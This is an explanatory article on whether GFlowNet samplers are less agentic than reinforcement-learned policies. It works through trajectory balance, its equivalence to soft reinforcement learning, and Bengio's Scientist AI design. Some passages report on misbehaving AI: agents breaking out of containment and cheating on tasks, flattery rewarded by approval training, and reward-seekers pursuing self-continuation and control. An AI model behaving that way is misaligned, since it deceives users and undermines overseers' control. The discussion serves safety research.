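# Are GFlowNet-trained samplers less agentic than reinforcement-learned policies?

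## What is a GFlowNet, and what would make one agentic?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects one piece at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score that the designers supply, so an object that scores 4 should turn up four times as often as one that scores 1. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, introduced the method in 2021 as a way to propose candidate drug molecules. They have since used it to sample scientific hypotheses in proportion to how plausible they are given the data.

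Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the inventors of GFlowNets, wants to build a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. He names GFlowNets among the tools for training such a system. But a GFlowNet takes actions in sequence, gets a reward at the end and changes its behaviour accordingly. That is also a fair description of reinforcement learning, the technique Bengio holds largely responsible for AI systems that seek goals. This raises the question of whether a GFlowNet is any less of an agent than a network trained by reinforcement learning and, if so, why.

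### Policies, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It starts in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, and takes an action that leads to a new state. This repeats until the episode ends, perhaps in checkmate. The program receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. Training adjusts the network to make the average reward as high as possible.

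Suppose an episode can end in three ways, with rewards of 1, 3 and 4. By the usual standard of maximizing expected reward, the best policy produces the third result every time. That suits chess but not some other problems, and the GFlowNet was first developed for one of those.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2021) considers a drug-design laboratory that can test molecules in large batches but only for a few rounds. Before each round, a program scores candidates with a quick estimate, which may be wrong, of how well they bind to a protein. If the program fills the batch with near-copies of the top-scoring molecule, one error in the estimate can waste the whole round. Drawing the batch from every high-scoring region reduces that risk.

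Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method for drawing such samples, moves from one candidate to the next by small random changes. It is slow when the good candidates lie far apart, and the space here is enormous. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 10<sup>60</sup> feasible small molecules. A GFlowNet does the searching once, during training. It is then an amortized sampler, which means it draws each new sample directly, without a new search.

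The smallest example that shows how a GFlowNet works has two letters, a and b. The program starts with nothing, adds either letter, and then stops or adds the other. The three possible finished objects, {a}, {b} and {a,b}, have rewards of 1, 3 and 4. The rewards sum to 8, so sampling in proportion to reward means producing {a} one time in eight, {b} three times in eight and {a,b} half the time. These probabilities are the sampling target, or target for short.

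Each partly built object is a state. The forward policy gives the probabilities of the next building step, and here is one that works. Begin with a with probability 3/8 and with b with probability 5/8. After a, stop with probability 1/3 and otherwise add b. After b, stop with probability 3/5 and otherwise add a. The arithmetic comes out right:

| Finished object | Reward | Target | Probability under the forward policy |
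|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 |
| {b} | 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8 |
| {a,b} | 4 | 1/2 | 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2 |

The probabilities 3/8 and 5/8 follow from the way the inventors thought of probability, as water in a network of pipes. Eight litres enter at the empty state and leave through three drains, one for each finished object. The drain for {a} takes 1 litre, the drain for {b} takes 3, and the drain for {a,b} takes 4. The amount passing through a state is its flow, and at every state in between, what comes in must equal what goes out. Two pipes lead to {a,b}, one from a and one from b, and the backward policy determines how much each carries. For a partly built or finished object, it gives the probability of each step that could have come last. If the split is even, each pipe carries 2 litres into {a,b}, so the state a must carry 1 + 2 = 3 litres and the state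 b must carry 3 + 2 = 5. The forward policy chooses each step in proportion to the flow through its pipe, so from the empty state it goes to a with probability 3/8 and to b with probability 5/8.

An uneven split also works. If all 4 litres for {a,b} come through a, the program should choose a first with probability 5/8, stop after a with probability 1/5, and always stop after b. This gives the same target probabilities as before. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) points out that each backward policy determines exactly one forward policy that matches the target, so designers can train the backward policy or fix it in advance as an even split.

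This bookkeeping matters because one object can be built in many orders. A program that treats each order as a separate result counts {a,b} twice and samples the three objects with probabilities 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3. The error is modest with two letters, but Bengio and colleagues showed that it can make large molecules exponentially more likely than small ones, because large molecules can be built in many more orders.

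Nobody can balance the flows by hand in a realistic case, so a neural network learns them. The most widely used training losses include trajectory balance, which Whitammer and colleagues proposed. It takes one complete building sequence, from the empty state s<sub>0</sub> to a finished object x, and compares two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB} = \left(\log \frac{Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

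P<sub>F</sub> is the forward policy, P<sub>B</sub> is the backward policy, and R(x) is the reward of the finished object. Z is the network's estimate of the flow at the start, which should end up equal to the sum of all rewards. The top of the fraction is the flow the forward policy currently sends along this sequence, and the bottom is the flow the sequence should carry given the reward. When the two flows are equal, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the loss are both 0.

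For example, suppose an untrained network makes every choice by a fair coin toss, with Z already correct at 8. For "a, then stop", the numerator is 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 and the denominator is 1. The loss is (log 2)², about 0.48, and training will make this sequence rarer. For "b, then stop", the numerator is again 2 but the denominator is 3, so training will make this sequence more common. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero on every complete sequence, the forward policy samples exactly in proportion to reward. A real network, with finite training, gets near zero without reaching it. The practice sequences can come from any source that covers all the possibilities, not just the network's current policy.

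The 2021 team trained a GFlowNet to assemble fragments into molecules that should bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein with a role in some heart and respiratory diseases. Simulating each binding took minutes, so the reward came from a second neural network fitted to the simulated scores of 300,000 molecules. The GFlowNet found many more distinct kinds of high-scoring molecule than a standard reinforcement learning method or a Markov chain method did. However, Jain and colleagues note that a GFlowNet does not always find the single best scorer, because there is a trade-off between variety and peak reward.

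### From molecules to hypotheses

The objects a GFlowNet samples can also be hypotheses, with each hypothesis's reward set to its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable it makes the observed data). By Bayes' rule, sampling in proportion to this reward is sampling from the posterior, the distribution of belief that a rational observer should hold after seeing the data. Computing a posterior exactly usually means summing over more hypotheses than any computer can list. Training a GFlowNet requires only the reward of one hypothesis at a time, and its estimate of Z converges on the sum as a by-product.

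In the two-letter example, let a stand for "it rained" and b for "the sprinkler was on", and suppose someone finds the grass wet. Up to a common scale, prior times likelihood is 1 for rain alone, 3 for the sprinkler alone and 4 for both. The forward policy above, with all its numbers unchanged, then draws explanations of the wet grass in proportion to their posterior probability.

Jain and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Tristan Deleu and co-workers built causal graphs, which show which variables influence which, by adding one arrow at a time. On problems small enough to check, the sampled graphs closely matched the exact posterior. More recently, Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, sampled decision trees, which classify data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Ten binary features and a depth of four already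 allow more than 10<sup>13</sup> such trees. They call tree-building a "sequential planning problem" and the GFlowNet a deep reinforcement learning policy, but they train it to sample from a posterior, which is very different from what a scheming agent does.

GFlowNets entered AI safety through their use in posterior sampling. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for Scientist AI and listed GFlowNet training among the methods for approximating its posteriors. LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is now developing the system, divides it into a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements, and an Explainer, which proposes explanations for the Predictor to weigh. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest design and describes the Explainer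 as a learned amortized proposal model, which is the kind of role GFlowNets fill.

### Four meanings of "agentic"

Much of the disagreement about whether such a system is an agent comes from running together several different properties.

One sense of "agentic" is choosing actions in sequence. A GFlowNet does this by construction, as does a program that prints a random number digit by digit. We therefore learn very little by calling a system agentic in this sense. Jain and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet's building steps are internal computation, not actions in an external environment, which is why each step leads to a known next state. When Mahfoud and colleagues speak of planning and reinforcement learning, they mostly have the sequence of steps in mind.

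Looking ahead is more demanding. Look-ahead here means internal computation about later steps that affects the present step. The correct probability of starting with b is 5/8, which depends on rewards that arrive only when building stops. But a network could output this probability without computing anything about later steps, just as a table with 5/8 written in it would. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their 2025 proposal between a chess network that outputs a move at once, which they call implicit planning, and a chess program that explicitly searches a tree of continuations. Whether a trained sampler is more like the network or the search program is an empirical question.

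Another part of agency is preferring some states of the world to others. The word "reward" is misleading here because a high reward need not express a preference. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent probability assigns it a higher number than sunshine without wanting rain. Similarly, in the wet-grass reading of the example, the 4 attached to {a,b} describes evidence. If the letters were instead instructions to a gardener's robot, and the 4 measured how much the gardener likes the result, the forward policy would be identical, but its outputs would now favour some outcomes over others because someone scored those outcomes more highly.

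Finally, systems differ in their means to act on the world. A program that prints two letters on a screen has almost none, but it gains some if those letters control the robot. This depends on how people deploy the network and can change without any change in training.

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, which credits earlier frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, describes agency using three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are, roughly, the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change things. Goal-directedness is roughly the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning, which includes planning and therefore look-ahead. Taking steps in sequence is not one of the pillars. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three pillars to pose the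 dangers that worry them, and Scientist AI is meant to have plenty of intelligence, narrow affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

The second pillar, goal-directedness, matters most and is the hardest to define. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call an agent goal-directed if it "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. In their examples, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way, to give high probability to the labels it observes, is not goal-directed, but one that puts double weight on one class has a preference. A language model that predicts human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but developers can easily make it so by reinforcement learning or merely by wrapping it in software that gives it a goal.

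The same algorithm can train both classifiers, with the same network and data, so that only the training objective differs. If that difference is enough to separate a system with a preference from one without, then goal-directedness at least sometimes comes from the objective and not from the learning method. The doubly weighted classifier may not, however, have a preference about the world in any sense that should frighten us. We can measure goal-directedness more usefully as the degree to which a system's outputs are selected for bringing about some outcomes over others. By that measure, the doubly weighted classifier scores very low, and a program trained to win users' approval scores higher.

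### Why Bengio expects goals from reinforcement learning

Bengio gives the fullest recent statement of the worry in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 essay prompted by a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their containment and cheated on tasks. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he is using shorthand for a mechanism, as when someone says that a plant seeks sunlight.

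Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. When an agent uses software tools or talks to people, its reward depends on the effects of its actions, so training favours networks that choose actions based on their effects. The system keeps this disposition after training ends and behaves as if rewards were still coming. A larger network, trained for longer, is better at finding actions that would have earned reward. Some goals, such as staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings, are useful for nearly any purpose. A capable enough reward-seeker can therefore be expected, without being told to, to pursue those goals as well.

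Training on rewards can go wrong in two further ways. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. Human approval is the standard example, since flattery often earns more of it than the truth does. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the general point that training a model to please trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence the outputs. Second, even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. The 2025 proposal describes a well-known experiment in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin normally sat at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the program ran past it to the end of the level anyway.

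The argument is less about reinforcement learning as an algorithm than it first appears. It requires a reward that depends on effects in the world and training that selects for getting that reward. A molecule-builder or a hypothesis-sampler gets its score from a formula or a fixed dataset, so its outputs can score highly without changing anything. Bengio also says that models pick up goals from imitating human text, because people with goals wrote it. That route to agency involves no reinforcement learning. The coin experiment points the other way, however. The designers specified the right reward, but what the program learned still stopped matching that reward as soon as conditions changed.

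### The training thesis and the target thesis

Two explanations are therefore available for why some trained networks end up as agents.

According to the training thesis, a network becomes agentic because of how it is trained. A network that gets its reward many steps after its first action has to choose its early steps by where they lead. Trial and error over long sequences should therefore build internal machinery for tracking outcomes and steering towards them, whatever the reward describes. That machinery may then steer towards things the designers never intended, as the coin-collector did. GFlowNet training has the same long sequences and late reward, and it is mathematically equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. If the training thesis is right, GFlowNets should acquire planning and goals much as other reinforcement learners do, and describing their target distribution as a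 posterior should offer little reassurance.

According to the target thesis, what matters is the distribution that the sampler is trained to match. If the target is a posterior over explanations, a perfectly trained sampler can only report what the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues emphasize in the 2025 proposal that the training objective has a single optimum, so at that optimum the system cannot choose among answers based on the influence they would have. The thesis also implies that a GFlowNet with a bad target would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues concede that if someone asks the system for plans, sampling the high-probability ones "might mimic reward maximization" and bring back similar risks.

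Bengio's present position restricts both the training target and the training process, so it does not fit neatly under either heading. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require the Bayesian posterior as the training target but add, "This alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice." They also require consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a model because of what happens in the world when its outputs are used. By their account, this excludes only those forms of reinforcement learning whose reward induces a preference about future states of the world, and a GFlowNet trained on a fixed dataset has no such reward.

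Suppose two networks, trained by different methods, both match the two-letter target exactly, producing {a} one time in eight, {b} three times in eight and {a,b} half the time. On either thesis, counting their finished outputs could not show that one is more of an agent than the other. If the training thesis is true, the difference must appear in the computation inside the networks, in the errors they make before training has converged, or in how they handle inputs unlike any in their training. Defenders of the target thesis have to explain why a fact about the perfect sampler should tell us much about the imperfect samplers that people can build.

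## Is GFlowNet training a form of reinforcement learning?

GFlowNet training is a form of soft reinforcement learning under conditions that most GFlowNets meet or nearly meet. In soft reinforcement learning, a program maximizes its reward plus the entropy of its policy, which measures how random its choices are. Because randomness adds to the total being maximized, the best policy usually spreads its choices over several good options, much as a GFlowNet does.

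The inventors of GFlowNets noticed in 2021 that training them resembles reinforcement learning. They proved that the two were equivalent for one narrow class of problems and believed that the equivalence did not hold for any others. This view was accepted for about two years.

### Why the match seemed to fail

In the narrow class, there is only one way to build each object, so a diagram of the states forms a tree whose branches never rejoin. Writing a sentence from left to right belongs to this class, since only one sequence of words produces a given sentence. Building a molecule falls outside it, as does the two-letter example, which has two routes to {a,b}.

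Suppose a soft reinforcement learner receives a reward of log R(x) whenever it finishes an object x. Its best policy follows each complete path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so each path to x has weight R(x). The two-letter example has four paths, with weights of 1 for "a, then stop", 3 for "b, then stop", and 4 for each of the two orders that lead to {a,b}. The weights sum to 12, and the two paths to {a,b} account for 8, so the policy produces {a,b} two thirds of the time instead of the target one half.

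This is the double counting described in the previous section, but more training could not fix it here, because even a perfect soft reinforcement learner samples each object in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths to the object. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues concluded in a later account of the theory that the equivalence holds only for trees.

### Changing the reward

The conclusion was too hasty, because nothing obliges us to use log R(x) as the whole reward. Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, kept log R(x) at the end and added a reward at every building step, equal to the logarithm of the backward policy's probability for that step. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so these extra rewards are really charges. A step into a state with only one possible predecessor is free, because log 1 is 0.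 With an even split, each of the two steps into {a,b} costs log 2, which halves the weight of its path:

| Path | Weight with log R alone | Probability | Weight with corrected reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then stop | 1 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/8 |
| b, then stop | 3 | 1/4 | 3 | 3/8 |
| a, then b | 4 | 1/3 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1/4 |
| b, then a | 4 | 1/3 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1/4 |

The probabilities of the two paths to {a,b} now add up to one half, the correct value. The probabilities of the individual steps are also correct. Paths that begin with a have a total weight of 3 and paths that begin with b have a total weight of 5, so the learner chooses a first with probability 3/8, as the GFlowNet's forward policy does.

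Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues (2023) independently found a different repair in *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning*. They gave the building steps zero reward and subtracted log n(x) from the final reward. For {a,b} that means log 4 − log 2, which again gives each path a weight of 2. Their method amounts to choosing the backward policy that makes all building orders of an object equally likely. It requires n(x), the number of paths to x, which can be huge. On a 64-by-64 grid, the number of paths to the far corner does not fit into a 64-bit integer. They therefore trained a second network to estimate log n(x), by running soft reinforcement learning backwards from the finished objects with every reward set to zero.

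*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) then generalized the result. Only the total reward along a path matters, so designers can spread it over the steps however they like, for instance by rewarding promising partial objects early.

### The proof

Let τ be a path that ends in the object x. Write π(τ) for the probability that the learner's policy follows it, and P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x) for the product of the backward policy's probabilities along it. The entropy bonuses along a path average out to −log π(τ), so a soft reinforcement learner with the corrected reward maximizes

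$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log R(x) + \log P_B(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

Now let Z be the sum of all rewards, and give each path the probability

$$q(\tau) = \frac{R(x)\, P_B(\tau \mid x)}{Z}$$

Putting q into the formula for J gives an identity that Tiapkin and colleagues prove:

$$J(\pi) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The learner therefore does best by following each path with probability q(τ). All that remains is to add up the paths that lead to the same object:

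$$\sum_{\tau \to x} q(\tau) = \frac{R(x)}{Z} \sum_{\tau \to x} P_B(\tau \mid x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

The last sum equals 1 because it adds up the backward policy's probabilities for every order in which x can be taken apart. So the best soft reinforcement learner samples each object in proportion to its reward, however many paths lead to it. Its best possible score is log Z, where Z is the flow at the start. At every later state, the soft value is also the logarithm of the flow through that state.

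### What the proof assumes

GFlowNet training is equivalent to reinforcement learning only if the backward policy stays fixed, because that policy is part of the reward. Many GFlowNets learn the backward policy alongside the forward policy, so the reward changes during training. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that one could treat this as a game between a player who sets rewards and another who collects them, but they leave the theory for later.

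Each building step must also have a known result. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a 2018 tutorial, explains that soft reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the results of actions are certain, but only to approximate inference when they are partly random. Randomness is a bigger problem for GFlowNets, because if steps are random and objects can be built in several orders, there may be no policy that matches the target. Deleu and colleagues found no consensus on how to guarantee one. GFlowNet designers seldom face this problem because they write the building rules themselves, but it would arise immediately for a robot in a kitchen, where the results of actions are uncertain.

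Finally, the proof sets both the discount and the weight on entropy to 1. In much of reinforcement learning, the discount makes later rewards count for less. Halving the entropy weight has the same effect on the policy as doubling every reward, so it squares the path weights in the two-letter example, from 1, 3, 2 and 2 to 1, 9, 4 and 4. The learner then produces {a,b} with probability 8/18, which matches neither the original target nor the target for squared rewards. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that also halving the penalties for building steps removes the distortion. The learner then samples in proportion to R(x)², a GFlowNet target with a reward exponent of 2.

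Without the entropy term, the learner looks for the single path with the highest total reward. In the example, the totals are 0 for "a, then stop", log 3 (about 1.10) for "b, then stop", and log 2 (about 0.69) for each path to {a,b}. The learner would therefore produce {b} every time, even though {a,b} has the highest reward before the correction. Its choice also depends on the backward policy. If the backward policy sent all of {a,b} through a, the path "a, then b" would keep its full log 4 and {a,b} would win. A GFlowNet samples the same distribution under both backward policies. The corrected reward makes sense only together with the entropy term, so the equivalence holds for soft reinforcement learning but not for ordinary reinforcement learning.

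### One loss under two names

The equivalence so far concerns the optimal policy, which two training methods could reach in quite different ways. The main GFlowNet losses, however, also match reinforcement learning losses in their formulas.

Take path consistency learning, an algorithm for soft reinforcement learning from 2017. Under the best policy, the soft value V at the start equals the sum of reward minus log-probability along a complete path, and it does so for every path. The algorithm squares whatever discrepancy it finds:

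$$\mathcal{L}_{PCL} = \left(-V(s_0) + \sum_{t}\left[r_t - \log \pi(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\right]\right)^2$$

Substitute the corrected rewards for r, and write V(s<sub>0</sub>) as log Z. The expression in the large brackets becomes

$$\log R(x) + \sum_t \log P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t) - \log Z - \sum_t \log P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$$

This is the logarithm inside the trajectory balance loss with its sign reversed, and squaring removes the sign. Deleu and colleagues prove the same for partial paths. Training a GFlowNet by trajectory balance with a fixed backward policy therefore means running a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

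Detailed balance, another common GFlowNet loss, compares the flow leaving a state in a single construction step with the flow the next state should receive from it. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is soft Q-learning, which compares an action's estimated value with its reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

A third pair matters more for language models, because developers often want to adjust an existing model. Relative trajectory balance, a GFlowNet loss from 2024, trains toward the existing model's distribution, reweighted so that outputs with a higher score become more probable. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that this loss equals that of Trust-PCL, a 2018 reinforcement learning algorithm, up to a constant factor. The reward needs no correction here, because the existing model already gives each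 path a probability, and the probabilities of the paths to an object add up to the right total.

| GFlowNet loss | Reinforcement learning counterpart | What each compares |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance (2022) | Path consistency learning (2017) | A whole path with the reward at its end |
| Detailed balance (2023) | Soft Q-learning (2017) | One step with the state it leads to |
| Relative trajectory balance (2024) | Trust-PCL (2018) | A whole path with its probability under an existing model and its score |

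Trust-PCL is a form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. Reinforcement learning for language models usually takes this form. The ideal result of such training is also a sampler with a definite target, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. Training to match a distribution therefore does not by itself distinguish GFlowNets from reinforcement-learned chatbots.

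The paper that introduced relative trajectory balance reported that KL-regularized reinforcement learning was inaccurate. In its demonstration, the existing model spread its points evenly over 25 clusters in a plane, while the target gave the clusters unequal weights. The reinforcement learning method missed some of the clusters in the target. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to the reward. The total reward along a path depended on more than the final point, so the method was trained toward a different distribution. With the reward corrected, REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method from 1992, recovered the target distribution as accurately as the GFlowNet loss did.

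Exact equivalence requires exact path probabilities, which large models do not always provide. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) applies trajectory balance to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps and so can reach the same text by many paths. In the ideal version, the reward determines only the total probability of a finished text, not the path that leads to it. The practical version approximates the path probabilities, so the proof motivates that version but does not guarantee it.

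### The gradient of trajectory balance

GFlowNet training is also linked to policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods. These methods run the current policy, find which paths did better than expected, and make those paths more likely, rather than checking estimates for consistency. The 2023 paper *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* showed this link, which we can derive in a few lines.

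Let g(τ) be the soft return of a path, the quantity whose average is J:

$$g(\tau) = \log R(x) + \log P_B(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi(\tau)$$

The trajectory balance loss is then (log Z − g(τ))², where Z is the network's current estimate. Suppose the practice paths come from the current policy. Training treats these paths as given and differentiates the loss with respect to the policy's parameters. Only the term log π(τ) depends on those parameters, so half the average gradient is

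$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \mathcal{L}_{TB}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\log Z - g(\tau))\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

A policy gradient method, by contrast, increases J directly, using

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[g(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\right]$$

The average of ∇ log π(τ) is zero because the probabilities of all paths always sum to 1. We can therefore subtract any constant from g(τ) without affecting ∇J. If we subtract log Z, the two right-hand sides differ only in sign, so gradient descent on the trajectory balance loss is, on average, the same as gradient ascent on the soft return.

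Reinforcement learning researchers call a constant such as log Z a baseline. It is the expected result, and training reinforces only paths whose soft return exceeds it. In the previous section's example, the untrained network makes every choice by a coin toss, so each of its four paths has probability 1/4. The baseline is log 8. The soft return of "a, then stop" is log 1 + log 4 = log 4, which is below the baseline, so training makes that path rarer. "b, then stop" has a soft return of log 12 and becomes more common. Each path to {a,b} has a soft return of log 8, equal to the baseline, so training makes it neither rarer nor more common, and the network already produces {a,b} the correct half of the time.

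The identity fails when the practice paths come from somewhere other than the current policy. Trajectory balance still works in that case, and in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage over methods that must reweight such data. Path consistency learning has the same advantage, so the advantage does not distinguish GFlowNets from reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues themselves describe their samplers as trained by maximum-entropy (soft) reinforcement learning, and one of them, Esmeralda Whitammer, led the work that introduced trajectory balance.

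### Reinforcement learning algorithms on GFlowNet problems

If the mathematics is right, ordinary reinforcement learning software should be able to train a GFlowNet. The 2021 paper reported poor results from trying this. Tiapkin and colleagues found that those experiments gave no rewards for building steps and used the wrong weight on entropy, so the algorithms were optimizing a different objective.

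They repeated the comparison with the corrected reward, using Munchausen DQN, a 2020 extension of the reinforcement learning algorithm that learned to play Atari games. On artificial grids, it approached the target distribution faster than three GFlowNet losses did when all used the same fixed backward policy. When the GFlowNets could learn their backward policies, the subtrajectory balance loss sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN. In designing molecules to bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, the protein used in the original GFlowNet experiments, Munchausen DQN found more distinct kinds of high-scoring molecule than any other method tested.

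Deleu and colleagues tested the pairs of losses directly. One of their tasks was to sample evolutionary trees for six sets of species, favouring trees that need few mutations. They measured the correlation between the log-probability that a sampler gave to a tree and the tree's score, which would be 1 for a perfect sampler. The correlations for detailed balance and soft Q-learning never differed by more than 0.05, and neither did those for trajectory balance and path consistency learning. The two GFlowNet losses differed much more on the third set of species, where detailed balance reached 0.86 and trajectory balance only 0.58. The choice of loss therefore mattered much more than whether it came from GFlowNet or reinforcement learning research.

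*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant method for large-scale reinforcement learning of language models. PPO collects a batch of paths, estimates how much better or worse than expected each step turned out, and updates the policy several times on the same batch. It limits, or "clips", the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the batch. The adapted version, Ent-PPO, uses the corrected reward and gives entropy its required weight of 1. It also includes a term that tracks how the policy's entropy changes between updates.

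Zykova-Myzina and colleagues compared Ent-PPO with four GFlowNet-style losses and with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. On three problems small enough to compute the target exactly, with between 65,536 and 161,051 possible objects, Ent-PPO matched or beat every other method even with a single update per batch, which reduces it to a well-tuned policy gradient method. It also performed best on two larger molecule-building tasks, although TRPO was close behind on the harder one.

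They give exact figures for the Ising model, a standard problem in physics. Here the model is a 16-by-16 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to agree. The grid has 2<sup>256</sup> possible arrangements. The table shows a lower and an upper estimate of log Z for each method. The lower estimate is computed from the sampler's own output. The upper estimate is computed from arrangements that a specialized algorithm drew from very nearly the true distribution, and it rises sharply if the trained sampler is very unlikely to produce some of them. The two estimates would be equal for a perfect sampler.

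| Method | Origin | Estimates of log Z, milder target | Estimates of log Z, sharper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ent-PPO, two updates per batch | Reinforcement learning | 238.48 and 238.83 | 310.47 and 310.50 |
| Trajectory balance | GFlowNets | 238.40 and 238.95 | 310.47 and 310.51 |
| TRPO | Reinforcement learning | 237.26 and 243.95 | 310.39 and 310.71 |
| Detailed balance | GFlowNets | 234.91 and 336.37 | 309.53 and 525.82 |

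Ent-PPO and trajectory balance are practically tied, while detailed balance fails badly. In sample after sample from detailed balance, nearly all the spins pointed in the same direction, although the target gives each arrangement the same probability as the one with every spin flipped. As with the evolutionary trees, two GFlowNet losses differ much more from each other than the best GFlowNet loss differs from the best reinforcement learning method.

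Zykova-Myzina and colleagues also tried removing the entropy-tracking term. This made little difference with four updates per batch, but with 16 or 32 the sampler settled further from the target. They are right that standard PPO, even with the corrected reward, would not sample from the target. But it does not always concentrate on the object with the highest reward, as they say it does. The two-letter learner that always picks {b} is a counterexample.

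### What follows for agency

Nobody can any longer argue that GFlowNets are safe because their training is not reinforcement learning. Yoshua Bengio does not argue this. He co-authored both of Deleu's papers on the equivalence, and his requirement of consequence invariance excludes only some kinds of reinforcement learning.

This supports the training thesis. If long sequences and late rewards build planning and goals into soft reinforcement learners, they do the same to GFlowNets. Two networks with the same starting weights, training trajectories and loss will end up with the same weights, so whether one is an agent can't depend on whether its designer called the loss path consistency learning or trajectory balance.

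Maximizing a soft return is not enough to make a GFlowNet an agent, though, because every policy is optimal for some soft reinforcement learning problem. If the reward for each step is the logarithm of the probability that a given policy assigns to that step, then no other policy earns a higher soft return, by the same reasoning as in the proof. For example, a fair die and a program that prints random digits are both optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, because only entropy is left to maximize, but neither is an agent.

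The equivalence also leaves open what the reward measures. When the two-letter objects are explanations of wet grass, the corrected reward consists of the logarithm of prior times likelihood and a penalty for the order of building. Neither depends on what happens after someone reads the explanation. Bengio's account of how reinforcement learning produces goals relies on rewards that depend on effects in the world, and relabelling a GFlowNet as a reinforcement learner does not make its reward depend on such effects. Conversely, if R(x) were the number of people who clicked on x, trajectory balance would train the network to favour objects that get clicks, just as path consistency learning would.

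Whether GFlowNets are less agentic than reinforcement-learned policies depends on which policies we compare them with. A GFlowNet does not differ in kind from a soft reinforcement learner that has the corrected reward and the same target. It clearly differs from a reinforcement learner that simply maximizes its reward, because that learner settles on one best result while the GFlowNet keeps sampling all the possible results.

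## How different is sampling in proportion to reward from maximizing it?

A maximizer puts all its probability on the object with the highest score, however narrow the margin, whereas a GFlowNet gives an object that scores twice as high as another only twice the probability. This is the most intuitive reason to expect a GFlowNet to be milder, and under some conditions the difference is very large.

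### The case for a milder sampler

The case for a difference is strongest when the reward contains a mistake. Suppose a million molecules bind well to a protein and each scores 1, while one useless molecule scores 100 because of an error in the scoring network. A maximizer that searches well enough will find the useless molecule and produce nothing else. A GFlowNet that matches its target distribution will produce the useless molecule with probability 100/1,000,100, or about once in ten thousand draws. Training does not push it above that rate, because the trajectory balance loss penalizes producing an object too often as well as too rarely.

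The same reasoning applies to plans. An extreme plan may score highest, but if a great many ordinary plans score nearly as well, a proportional sampler will almost always produce an ordinary one.

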